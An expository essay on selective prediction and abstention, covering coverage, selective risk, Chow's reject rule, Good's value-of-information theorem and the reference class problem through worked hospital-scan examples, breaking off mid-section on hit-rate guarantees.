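# Judging a model's uncertainty at each input, and the cost of accepting or rejecting its predictions as a whole

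## Predictions, abstention and the two ways to use an imperfect model

Selective prediction means using a statistical model on some cases and not others, based on an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong on each. The alternative is to judge the model once, as a whole, and use it everywhere or nowhere. Since the 1950s, engineers have designed systems that decline some cases, and the same choice now comes up in medicine and AI safety research.

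Suppose a hospital tests a tumour-detection program on 1,000 old scans whose correct answers it already has. The program gets 10 of the 950 ordinary scans wrong and 20 of the 50 scans of a rare kind, so it errs on 30 scans overall, or 3%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, observes that models tend to do well on typical examples and struggle with outliers and rare events.

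The hospital can let the program read every scan and accept the 30 errors. It can drop the program and have its radiologists read all 1,000 scans. Or it can let the program read the 950 ordinary scans, with 10 errors, and send the 50 rare ones to a radiologist. The third option looks best, but it requires a way to tell the 50 from the 950 before anyone knows the answers, and finding one is most of the difficulty.

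Regulators have tended either to let a model run unsupervised or to require human oversight of every use. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only a handful of medical products built on machine learning to run without human supervision, all for low-risk settings, and expected clinicians to oversee every use of the rest. The paper proposes that the software instead give guidance on easy cases and pass difficult ones to an expert.

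### Coverage and selective risk

An *input* $x$ is the single case on which the model must now predict or act, such as one scan. The model $f$ returns a *prediction* $f(x)$, and the true outcome is $y$. A *loss* $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction is given the true outcome. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, though a hospital could well assign a larger loss to a missed tumour than to a false alarm.

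To *abstain* is to give no prediction for an input and leave it to the *fallback*, which is whatever happens next. The fallback may be a person's decision, a safe default action by the system, or no action. In Rabanser's examples, a doubtful tumour image goes to a radiologist, a borderline loan application goes to a human analyst, and a self-driving car in dense fog slows down or stops.

The *selector* $g$ is a function that determines whether to use the prediction for each input, where $g(x) = 1$ means using it and $g(x) = 0$ means abstaining. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) is the source of the definitions in general use. It also allows values in between, so that $g(x) = 0.7$ means using the prediction with probability 0.7. A common selector applies a threshold to a confidence score, such as the highest probability that the model assigns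 to any answer. When people call a model "sure" about an input, they usually mean that this score is above the threshold. The model also computes this score, which can be high when the answer is wrong.

Two quantities describe how a selector performs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the system uses the model's prediction:

$$\phi(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[g(X)]$$

*Selective risk* is the average loss on those inputs:

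$$R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\, g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}$$

Both expectations are over the distribution of inputs and outcomes. The numerator includes loss only from accepted predictions, so dividing by coverage gives the average loss per accepted prediction. If the hospital abstains on exactly the 50 rare scans, coverage is 950/1,000, or 95%, and selective risk is 10/950, or about 1%.

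With the 0-or-1 loss, selective risk is the probability that an accepted prediction is wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this the risk of a "silent" failure, and suggests that a clinic could report it to a patient whose prediction the system has accepted. It is an average over every patient whose prediction passed the threshold, though the patient will probably think it is more specific to them.

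### The risk-coverage curve

Every threshold gives one pair of coverage and selective risk, and the pairs together make a curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out the construction. Rank the $n$ test cases from least to most uncertain. Accept the first, then the first two, and so on. After $i$ cases, coverage is $i/n$ and selective risk is the total loss so far divided by $i$. Plot coverage along the bottom and risk up the side. (El-Yaniv and Wiener draw it with the axes the other way round.)

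Suppose the program's score ranks all the ordinary scans as more certain than the rare ones and is otherwise uninformative. Apart from fluctuations at very low coverage, where one mistake changes the average a lot, the curve stays flat at about 1% until coverage reaches 95% and then climbs to 3%. If the score were unrelated to the errors, the curve would be flat at 3%, and abstaining would create work for radiologists without making the accepted predictions more reliable. If the score ranked the rare scans as the most certain, the curve would start at around 40% and fall as coverage grows.

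So abstention doesn't help by itself, because the curve depends on the order in which the score ranks the cases. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 90% of the predictions given 90% confidence should be right. Rabanser concludes that the usual ways of improving calibration leave the curve unchanged, because they stretch or squeeze the scores but keep their order.

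At the right-hand end of the curve, coverage is 1. The system accepts every prediction, so selective risk equals the model's ordinary error rate, which is 3% for the scans. At the left-hand end, coverage is 0 and the system rejects every prediction. El-Yaniv and Wiener count this as a trivial way to reach zero risk, although strictly the formula gives 0/0, because there are no accepted predictions to average over. An *all-or-nothing rule*, which accepts all of a model's predictions or rejects them all, can only choose one of these two ends. Selective prediction can also choose points between them, though it may still choose an end if the scores are bad enough or the fallback is good enough.

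The risk-coverage curve does not show what happens to rejected inputs. A model that rejects every scan makes no errors, but the hospital then has to read all 1,000. Choosing a point on the curve therefore requires a preference that the curve does not supply, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* distinguishes three ways to express one. One can set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk, or assign a penalty to each abstention and minimise the total penalty for errors and abstentions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) takes the first approach, looking for the selector that meets a risk target with the greatest coverage.

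Researchers often compare methods by the area under the curve, where lower is better. For the scans, the area is about 1.1% with the useful score and 3% with the useless one. The area estimates the expected selective risk if the target coverage were picked uniformly at random, which is not how systems are deployed. It gives 5% coverage as much weight as 95%, so it is of little use to a hospital that wants most of its scans read. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which applies the method to scientific reasoning, also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. Those two figures are closer to what a user needs.

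### Three things called uncertainty

People use the word "uncertainty" for at least three conditions, and they call for different responses.

The outcome itself is noisy. Two patients may have indistinguishable scans when only one of them has a malignant tumour. Statisticians call the resulting error irreducible, or the Bayes error, because no model that uses only the scan can avoid it, even with more training scans of the same sort. Abstaining helps here only if the fallback adds new information, such as a biopsy, since a radiologist looking at the same image faces the same ambiguity.

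Another kind of uncertainty is ignorance that more data would remove. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate it with a well-known parable in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one, and the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The tank story should not be read as history, but the agenda also includes a similar one from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich about his own laboratory. People there had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

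In the tank case, "the label follows the type of tank" and "the label follows the brightness" both fit every training picture. They are *surviving hypotheses*, candidate explanations that the data seen so far have not ruled out. They agree on a bright picture of a Soviet tank but disagree on a bright picture of an American tank. This kind of uncertainty therefore depends on the input, and abstaining where the hypotheses disagree lets the system ask a person for a single label that rules one of them out.

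Finally, every hypothesis in the model may be wrong because the labels depend on something none of them represents. The surviving hypotheses can then all agree on an input and all be wrong, and a score based on their disagreement won't reveal the error. Taylor and colleagues want learning systems that detect when the world contains patterns none of their hypotheses can model well, and they judge the one framework they cite for this to have severe limitations. All-or-nothing rejection is easiest to justify when the whole model is in doubt, because if the confidence score comes from that model, using it to sort the model's good predictions from its bad ones is close to circular.

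A single score usually doesn't show whether a model is uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because the training data included too few similar inputs. For example, either can lead to a probability of 55% for a scan.

### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it now receives. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to receive patients from another region. Coverage, selective risk and the ordinary error rate are averages over a distribution, so they change when the distribution changes.

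Split the inputs into kinds, and let kind $k$ make up a share $p_k$ of the cases and have error rate $r_k$. The overall error rate is

$$R = \sum_k p_k\, r_k$$

In the hospital's trial, the program's overall error rate was 0.95 × 1.05% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. If a new clinic refers so many unusual patients that the rare kind makes up half of the scans, the overall error rate rises to about 20%, even though the program has not changed.

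The formula also shows why an error rate measured before deployment is little help in judging one unfamiliar input. A kind of scan that never occurred in the trial had $p_k = 0$, so its error rate dropped out of the sum. The program could be wrong on every such scan and the trial's error rate would still have been 3%. The program could also be wrong on every scan of a kind that did occur, if that kind made up 3% of the trial and the program made no other errors.

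Shift can also damage the model's uncertainty scores, which are the obvious thing to check on a new input. Rabanser reports that scores may become less confident on data from a new domain, which gives an early warning, or they may become unreliable, so that the selector abstains far too often or accepts inputs it should have rejected. Taylor and colleagues describe ordinary neural networks as notoriously overconfident. They also point out that using a system can cause the shift. Spammers rewrite their messages once a filter is running, and in the tank story the Soviets might start to disguise their tanks. A statistical guarantee that depends on the data being similar before and after deployment then no longer applies.

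### Where the reject option came from

The older name for abstention, the "reject option", comes from machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a paper on recognising characters on business documents such as cheques (reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). A reading head turned each magnetic-ink character into an electrical signal, which the machine compared with a template for every possible character. Worn print and noise in the device could make two templates fit almost equally well. A simple safeguard was to reject the character whenever the second-best match was too close to the best.

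To find the best possible rule, Chow treated the problem as a statistical decision and gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Errors could have different weights, since misreading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a nine. The system that minimised the expected loss had a channel for each character and one for rejection. In his 1970 paper, Chow worked out the trade-off between the error rate and the rejection rate under the best rule, which rejects an input when its probability of error exceeds a threshold.

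In a 1972 paper, also reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell examined a consequence of that result. If the model's probabilities are right, the rejection rates at the various thresholds determine the error rate. An engineer can therefore run the machine on new, unlabelled characters and compare the number it rejects with the number the model implies. A mismatch is evidence against the model as a whole.

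Safety researchers turned to abstention for a different reason. Chow minimised an average, which suits a bank because it can usually correct a misread cheque. Taylor and colleagues consider systems in which one small mistake could have catastrophic consequences, and they ask for guarantees that after a certain period the system makes no significant mistakes. By that standard a selective risk of 1% is too high, because it means about 100 undetected errors among 10,000 accepted predictions. For the same reason, they reject methods that promise to be right 95% of the time, and look instead to learners that answer "I don't know" whenever the hypotheses they haven't ruled out disagree. This can greatly reduce coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, a selector that guarantees zero errors has to reject everything on some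 distributions of inputs.

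## The argument for deciding input by input

When no single error would be catastrophic, we can assign a loss to each error and each abstention and add up the losses. Accepting every prediction, rejecting every prediction and deciding case by case then each have an average loss, and the basic argument for selective prediction is an inequality between these three averages.

Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss from using the model's prediction at input $x$, and let $c(x)$ be the expected cost of the fallback there, in the same units. The fallback's cost includes everything that follows from abstaining, such as a radiologist's time, the patient's wait and the radiologist's own mistakes. The average losses are

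$$\text{accept all: } \mathbb{E}[r(X)] \qquad \text{reject all: } \mathbb{E}[c(X)] \qquad \text{decide at each input: } \mathbb{E}[\min(r(X), c(X))]$$

Call the last policy the *local rule*. It uses the prediction where $r(x)$ is below $c(x)$ and the fallback where it is above.

The smaller of two numbers never exceeds either of them, so the local rule cannot lose more than accepting all or rejecting all. To see how much less it loses, write $(a)_+$ for $a$ when $a$ is positive and for 0 otherwise. At every input,

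$$r = \min(r,c) + (r-c)_+ \qquad \text{and} \qquad c = \min(r,c) + (c-r)_+$$

If $r$ is larger than $c$, for instance, the minimum is $c$ and the remainder is $r-c$. If it isn't, the minimum is $r$ and the remainder is 0. Taking averages on both sides shows that accepting all loses $\mathbb{E}[(r-c)_+]$ more than the local rule, and rejecting all loses $\mathbb{E}[(c-r)_+]$ more. The better of the two all-or-nothing rules therefore loses

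$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}[(r-c)_+],\; \mathbb{E}[(c-r)_+]\big)$$

more than the local rule. One of these terms measures the harm from using predictions that should have gone to the fallback, and the other measures the waste from discarding predictions that were good enough.

Neither quantity inside the expectations can be negative, so if an expectation is zero, the quantity inside it is zero on essentially every input. The gap is therefore zero only if $r \le c$ everywhere or $r \ge c$ everywhere. If all of a model's predictions beat the fallback, or none do, there is no reason to decide case by case, even if the model is far more reliable on some inputs than on others.

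### Chow's rule

Chow's rule is the special case in which the fallback costs the same everywhere. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing and every abstention costs $c$. The best prediction at $x$ is the most probable label. If its probability is $p_{\max}(x)$, then $r(x) = 1 - p_{\max}(x)$, and the local rule uses the prediction when $1 - p_{\max}(x) < c$, or equivalently when

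$$p_{\max}(x) > 1 - c$$

If an error has a loss of $L$ and an abstention has a loss of 1, then by the same comparison, using the prediction has the lower expected loss when its probability of error is below $1/L$. At $1/L$, the two choices have the same expected loss. With only two possible labels, the more probable one is right at least half the time, so abstaining is never better if its loss is more than half that of an error.

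An engineer can apply the rule without knowing the probabilities exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$. Once the probability of a positive label is known to exceed 0.8, the decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A selector only has to get the sign of $r(x) - c(x)$ right.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that a user who sets a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage, instead of a loss for each rejection, needs the same form of selector. The selector accepts inputs where $r(x)$ is below a threshold, rejects those where it is above, and may have to accept those where it equals the threshold with a fixed probability. This holds for any fixed model, even one whose predictions are not the best available, as long as $r(x)$ is the expected loss of the model's actual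 predictions.

### One thousand inputs

Take 1,000 inputs, with invented numbers. The model has a 1% chance of error on each of 900 easy inputs and a 40% chance on each of 100 hard ones, so one should expect 9 errors among the easy inputs and 40 among the hard ones. An abstention costs 1, and for now the fallback makes no mistakes. The expected totals depend on the cost of an error:

| Cost of an error | Accept all | Reject all | Local rule | Saving over the better all-or-nothing rule |
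|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 1,000 | 98 | 0 |
| 10 | 490 | 1,000 | 190 | 300 |
| 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 280 | 700 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 1,000 | 550 | 450 |
| 200 | 9,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

When an error has a loss of 10, using the prediction has an expected loss of 0.1 at an easy input and 4 at a hard one. The local rule accepts the predictions at the easy inputs, for a total expected loss of 90, and abstains at the hard ones, for a total loss of 100. Compared with accepting every prediction, it reduces the expected loss by 3 at each of the 100 hard inputs, which accounts for the 300 in the table.

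At an error cost of 50, rejecting all is now better than accepting all. The local rule still makes the same decisions, but its saving now comes from the 900 easy inputs, where the prediction has an expected loss of 0.5 and the fallback has a loss of 1. At an error cost of 200, the prediction has an expected loss of 2 even on an easy input, so the local rule rejects everything and deciding input by input saves nothing. It also saves nothing at the other end of the table, where the error cost is so low that the local rule accepts everything.

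Deciding input by input saves the most, about 716, when an error costs about 20.4, which is also where accepting all predictions and rejecting all of them cost the same. The saving is the smaller of $\mathbb{E}[(r-c)_+]$ and $\mathbb{E}[(c-r)_+]$. As the cost of an error rises, the first grows and the second shrinks, so the smaller of the two peaks where they are equal, which happens exactly when $\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}[c]$. Deciding input by input would therefore save the most when people who agree on the error rates and costs still find it a close call whether to deploy a model at all.

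Rabanser warns that the relative costs of errors and abstentions are often hard to specify, and that a wrong figure skews the threshold. In this example, though, the local rule makes the same decisions whenever an error costs between 2.5 and 100 extra readings, while the choice between accepting all and rejecting all flips at 20.4. A hospital that can't say whether an error is as bad as 10 extra readings or 50 would have to settle that before accepting or rejecting all the scans, but not before dividing them. The range is this wide because the two error rates, 1% and 40%, are far apart. If error rates were spread evenly between them, some inputs would lie close to any threshold, although a wrong decision about those inputs would do little harm.

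A perfect fallback is a generous assumption. Suppose an error costs 50 and the radiologist also errs on 10% of the hard inputs. Abstaining on one then costs 1 for the reading and 5 for the expected mistakes, a total of 6, still far below the model's expected loss of 20. But if the hard scans are ambiguous to everyone and the radiologist errs on 40% of them too, abstaining costs 21, and using the model's prediction is slightly better even though it is very doubtful. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) covers such cases by stating Chow's rule with a cost that varies by input, so that the threshold for $p_{\max}(x)$ is $1 - c(x)$.

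Limiting the average error rate, instead of assigning a loss to each error and abstention, can lead a system to take bad risks on hard inputs because its low error rate on easy ones keeps the average down. Suppose the hospital asks for the highest coverage at which selective risk is no more than 2%. The 900 easy inputs have an average error rate of 1%, so the optimal selector accepts all of them and about 24% of the hard ones, picked at random, each with a 40% chance of error. If the loss is 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention, accepting one of those hard inputs has an expected loss of 4, compared with 1 for abstaining.

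### When the selector makes mistakes

The local rule in the table depends on knowing which inputs are hard, which a real selector has to infer from a score. Suppose an error costs 50 and the selector flags 80 of the 100 hard inputs for the fallback, along with 50 of the easy ones. The 130 abstentions cost 130. Among the accepted inputs, the 850 easy ones produce 8.5 expected errors and the 20 hard ones produce 8, and these 16.5 errors cost 825. The total is 955, only slightly less than the 1,000 for rejecting everything.

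This selector sorts 930 of the 1,000 inputs correctly, yet it forfeits nine-tenths of the possible saving, because the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. If $g^*$ is the local rule and $g$ is any other selector, $g$ loses

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|r(X) - c(X)|\;\mathbf{1}\{g(X) \neq g^*(X)\}\,\big]$$

more than the local rule, where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. An easy input sent to the fallback wastes 0.5, so the 50 of them waste 25. A hard input that slips through loses 19, so the 20 of them lose 380. Adding 405 to the local rule's 550 gives 955.

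A selector can't be judged by its accuracy alone. One missed hard input does as much damage as 38 needless referrals, so a more cautious selector could be less accurate and still be better. If it flagged 90 of the hard inputs and 200 of the easy ones, it would sort only 790 inputs correctly, but the total cost would fall to 840. The original selector looks much more useful when an error costs 10, because its total cost is then 295, against 490 for accepting every prediction.

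A selector can also make things worse. Suppose an error costs 10 and the selector flags 10% of the inputs at random. The 100 abstentions cost 100, and the remaining 900 inputs have an expected cost of 441, which is 90% of 490. The total is 541, compared with 490 for accepting every prediction. Flagging at random mixes the two all-or-nothing rules, so its expected cost always lies between theirs.

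With a fixed abstention cost, a threshold on a score reproduces the local rule if the score orders inputs the same way as $r(x)$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* calls such a score a *proper uncertainty score* and proposes learning one from examples. The simpler of its two methods runs the finished classifier on labelled data, records the loss on each example, and trains a second model to predict that loss from the input. The paper proves that both methods yield the right order with unlimited data.

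Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, arrive at the same ordering from the theory of hypothesis tests. They treat "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong" as rival hypotheses about each input. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, identifies the test that lets through the fewest wrong predictions for a given share of correct ones rejected. It puts a threshold on the ratio

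$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c$ and $p_w$ are the densities of the inputs that the model gets right and wrong. Multiplying this ratio by the overall odds of a correct prediction gives the odds at $x$. When every error costs the same, ranking inputs by $s(x)$ is therefore the same as ranking them by $r(x)$.

Heng and Soh also prove that the model's highest probability gives the best ranking if the model is calibrated. This requires more than calibration in the usual sense, because the probability must be correct given everything in the input that bears on the answer, not just on average over inputs with the same score. For example, a model that reported 95.1% confidence on each of the 1,000 inputs and got 951 right would be calibrated in the usual sense, but its confidence would not distinguish hard inputs from easy ones.

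### The value of looking at the input

The lowest expected loss is the smaller of $\mathbb{E}[r]$ and $\mathbb{E}[c]$ if one chooses before the input arrives, and the local rule's loss if one chooses afterwards. Decision theorists call the difference the *value of information*, and the best-known proof that it cannot be negative is in a 1967 note by I. J. Good.

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Someone wants to bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others about the race. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, each probability correctly measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a win, so it is hard to see why a bettor should prefer the one based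 on more evidence. Good answered that acting on the one based on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility as acting on the other.

Suppose an agent must choose an act $A_j$ without knowing which hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of that act if $H_i$ is true. The agent can choose now, or first make a free observation whose possible results are $E_1, E_2, \ldots$, exactly one of which will occur. Define

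$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

This is the part that result $E_k$ contributes to the expected utility of act $A_j$. An agent who chooses now has to pick a single act for all the results, and the best of them has expected utility $\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$. An agent who looks first updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem and picks the best act for the result that has occurred, which gives $\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)$. And

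$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

because choosing the best act separately for each result can't do worse than keeping one act throughout. The two sides are equal only when some single act is best for every result that might occur.

In selective prediction, the acts are using the prediction and abstaining, and the observation is the input or the score computed from it. We minimize losses instead of maximizing utilities. Equality holds exactly when $r-c$ never changes sign.

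Good also treated the agent's existing evidence as a record. He regarded consulting the record as another observation, worth making if it takes negligible resources. A confidence score that the model has already computed is such a record, but an all-or-nothing rule does not use it.

The selector that flagged inputs at random raised the expected cost from 490 to 541, but it is not a counterexample, because Good's agent doesn't have to obey the flag. The agent would know the flag was random, ignore it, and accept everything, at a cost of 490. The same reasoning limits the usefulness of the selector that caught 80 of the 100 hard inputs. The inputs it does not flag have an average error rate of 1.9%, so at an error cost of 50, accepting them has an expected cost of 0.95 each, just under the cost of abstaining. Once an error costs more than about 52.7, the agent should ignore the selector and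 abstain on everything. A perfect selector remains useful up to an error cost of 100.

So the theorem's guarantee holds for someone who knows how much the evidence is worth. An older version of the argument, published by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, shows what this involves. She compared two ways of placing a long series of bets. In the first, the bettor knows only a general description of all the cases, and in the second, the bettor also knows which of several narrower descriptions fits each case. Torsell illustrates the comparison with coins drawn from a bag. The average coin is fair, but red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. If 40 of every 100 coins are red and the rest are blue, a bettor who can't see the colour expects to call 50 of 100 flips correctly. A bettor who can see it calls heads on red and tails on blue, and expects to be right 32 + 42 = 74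 times.

Hosiasson gave two arguments for preferring the narrower descriptions. In the first, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities equal the actual frequencies, and concluded that the better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much. In the second, she dropped the assumption that the probability of winning each kind of bet matches its frequency, and concluded only that the sum of the bettor's expected gains is at least as large. She preferred the second argument because she did not think that probabilities had to match frequencies. Good's theorem is also about expected gains, because all its probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief.

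A radiology department that trusts an overconfident score will expect savings from it but may get losses, and Good's theorem does not rule this out. Promising real savings requires Hosiasson's other assumption, that the probabilities guiding the decisions match how often the predictions turn out right.

The theorem has further conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its unrestricted conclusion clearly false. Making the observation must not burden the agent in any way that matters to them, including through lost time or distress. It also must not change how well the available acts would turn out. A second scan may reveal more about a tumour, but a month's delay may make surgery less likely to succeed. Finally, the agent must be sure of updating correctly and then choosing the best act, and a tired clinician at the end of a list of flagged scans may not manage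 either.

In Good's proof, the agent learns for certain which result occurred. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the proof to evidence that only shifts the agent's probabilities, as when a radiologist glances at a scan and thinks it looks somewhat unusual. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that when an agent's beliefs are too imprecise for a single probability, free evidence is not always worth having under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents. Such imprecision is common with unfamiliar inputs. If we know only that the model's error rate at $x$ is between 0.5% and 30%, and the threshold is 2%, comparing $r(x)$ with $c(x)$ gives no definite answer.

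### The premises

The argument rests on five premises.

1. Losses add up across inputs. The total then has one term for each input, and making every term as small as possible makes the total as small as possible. This fails where one wrong prediction can spoil the use of all the others.

2. A fallback exists, and its cost is known. The cost must also not depend on how many other inputs go there. If a hospital's radiologists have time for only 50 of the 100 hard scans, abstaining on one scan displaces another, and the places should go to the scans with the largest $r(x) - c(x)$. Costs are easiest to state when the fallback is another program. Rawat, Zaheer and colleagues (2021), in *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans*, let a small neural network answer when its highest probability was well ahead of its second-highest, and passed the other inputs to a large network whose computing cost they could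 measure.

3. The model's expected loss varies enough to cross the cost of the fallback. If the model had a 4.9% chance of error on all 1,000 inputs, it would still make 49 expected errors, and the local rule would save nothing at any price.

4. The selector tracks the crossing. It can misjudge the size of $r(x)$ as long as it gets the side right, and its mistakes matter in proportion to the distance between $r(x)$ and $c(x)$. Whether the scores of actual models are good enough is a question for measurement.

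5. Checking is cheap. The cost of the check falls on every input, including those where it changes nothing. With an error cost of 10, a perfect selector saves 0.3 per input, so a check that costs a third as much as an abstention would wipe out the gain. With an error cost of 50, the selector that catches 80 of the 100 hard inputs saves only 0.045 per input. Rawat and colleagues had a cheap check, because the small network's answer came with its own confidence score. On an image-classification benchmark, their two networks together matched the accuracy of the large one with 45% less computation, even though the small network had to run on every image.

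## How narrow "local" can be: evidence, reference classes and guarantees

The local rule depends on $r(x)$, the expected loss from using the prediction at an input. But a hospital sees any given scan only once, and the program is either right or wrong about it, which isn't enough to show how often it would be wrong. Any estimate of $r(x)$ has to come from other scans, and someone has to decide which ones to use.

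### Total evidence and the reference class

In Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a probability relates a hypothesis to a body of evidence, so a hypothesis has a probability for each body of evidence, and the logic alone doesn't pick between them. His answer, in *On the application of inductive logic* (Carnap, 1947), was a *requirement of total evidence*: whoever applies the logic must use all the relevant evidence they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes that he placed this requirement in the methodology of induction. Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers expected utility, later gave a reason to follow it.

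The total evidence for a scan includes the make of the scanner, the patient's age and history, and every pixel of the image. No other scan matches it on all of these.

Hans Reichenbach, who understood probabilities as frequencies, could not narrow a class to a single member, because such a class has no useful frequency. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) trace to him the advice to use the most specific class for which reliable data exist. Often several classes fit that description but give different probabilities, which is the *reference class problem*. In one version of a well-known puzzle, 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators were boy scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout there. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we treat him as a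 spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

(Taken literally, these numbers clear him. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, only ten people paid, so somebody is both, and that can only be Alfred. If 20 people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

A portable scan of a woman over 50 is in Alfred's position if, say, the program errs on 1% of scans of women over 50 and on 12% of scans from a portable machine, and almost no woman over 50 has had a portable scan. Defining probability as something other than frequency doesn't remove the difficulty, as Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) builds on his argument: a doctor who treats the probability as a degree of belief still has to work out which objective facts should constrain that belief.

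Machine learning doesn't remove the need to choose a reference class either. Roth and Tolbert argue that training a model amounts to finding the groupings automatically, and they cite evidence that equally accurate neural networks often make different predictions for the same case.

### Whether a single case has a risk of its own

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, sees little evidence that risk estimates converge as the reference class narrows. His example is the risk that a man called Sam will die within 12 months. An insurer can look up the death rate among people who match Sam on age, sex and smoking, then add diet, exercise and so on. If the rate settled down as the description grew, Dawid would call its limit Sam's "deep" risk. He sees little prospect of getting evidence that it does, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left.

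Dawid then starts from individual probabilities and checks them against group frequencies. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain for each day. We can check whether the average forecast matches the share of days with rain on any set of days picked out by information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days. Two forecasters who use the same information and pass every such check must, in the long run, give nearly the same forecasts. Group frequencies therefore nearly determine the individual probabilities, but only relative to a stated body of information and only in the limit, since one could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass. No method can guarantee in advance that its forecasts will pass.

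Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist. He advises giving up some detail, because forecasts based on a few characteristics are easier to get right than forecasts based on everything. If all we know about a prisoner is his category on a nine-category violence-risk scale, the valid forecast for him is the reoffending rate in that category.

Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, allow for individual risks and meet a similar obstacle. A group's risk is the average of its members' risks, but the outcomes cannot fully determine those individual risks. Suppose the program makes 10 errors on 100 scans. Each scan may have had a 10% chance of error, or 10 may have been bound to go wrong and the other 90 bound to go right. The records look the same in both cases, but a selector can help only in the second, where a perfect one is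 possible.

The argument for the local rule still holds because it doesn't depend on deep risk. Its inequality between averages is true when $r(x)$ means the expected loss given whatever description of the input the selector uses, even a single score. With a coarse description, the rule achieves only part of the possible improvement.

### What a narrow class costs

Suppose the program's true error rate on some class of scans is 1%, and the hospital wants to estimate it to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives

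$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.005^2} \approx 1{,}520$$

labelled scans. Now describe each scan by ten yes/no features, such as whether the machine was portable and whether the patient had had surgery. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible descriptions, so estimating the error rate for each takes about 1.6 million labelled scans. With twenty features it takes about 1.6 billion. These figures assume that the scans spread evenly over the descriptions. In practice they don't, and the rare descriptions, where the program is most likely to struggle, take longest to fill.

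The local rule needs fewer scans, because it depends only on whether the error rate is below the threshold, which is 10% when an error is as bad as 10 abstentions. A class with an error rate of 10% or more has less than a 5% chance of producing 29 correct readings in a row, so such a run is fair evidence that the program's predictions there are worth using. This reduces the total for 1,024 classes to about 30,000 scans. The advantage disappears as errors get more serious. If an error is as bad as 10,000 abstentions, each class needs about 30,000 correct readings in a row, and all 1,024 need about 31 million.

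### On average, in each group, at every input

A model can show doubt by giving a set of answers instead of one, such as a range of blood pressures or "benign or malignant". Write $C(x)$ for the set it gives at input $x$, and $\alpha$ for the share of misses we will tolerate, where a miss is a set that doesn't contain the true outcome. Statisticians call the probability that the set contains the outcome its "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of a selector, so *hit rate* is a safer name. A guarantee on the hit rate can have three strengths:

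$$\text{on average: } P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

$$\text{in each group } G \text{ on a list: } P(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G) \ge 1-\alpha$$

$$\text{at (almost) every input } x\text{: } P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha$$

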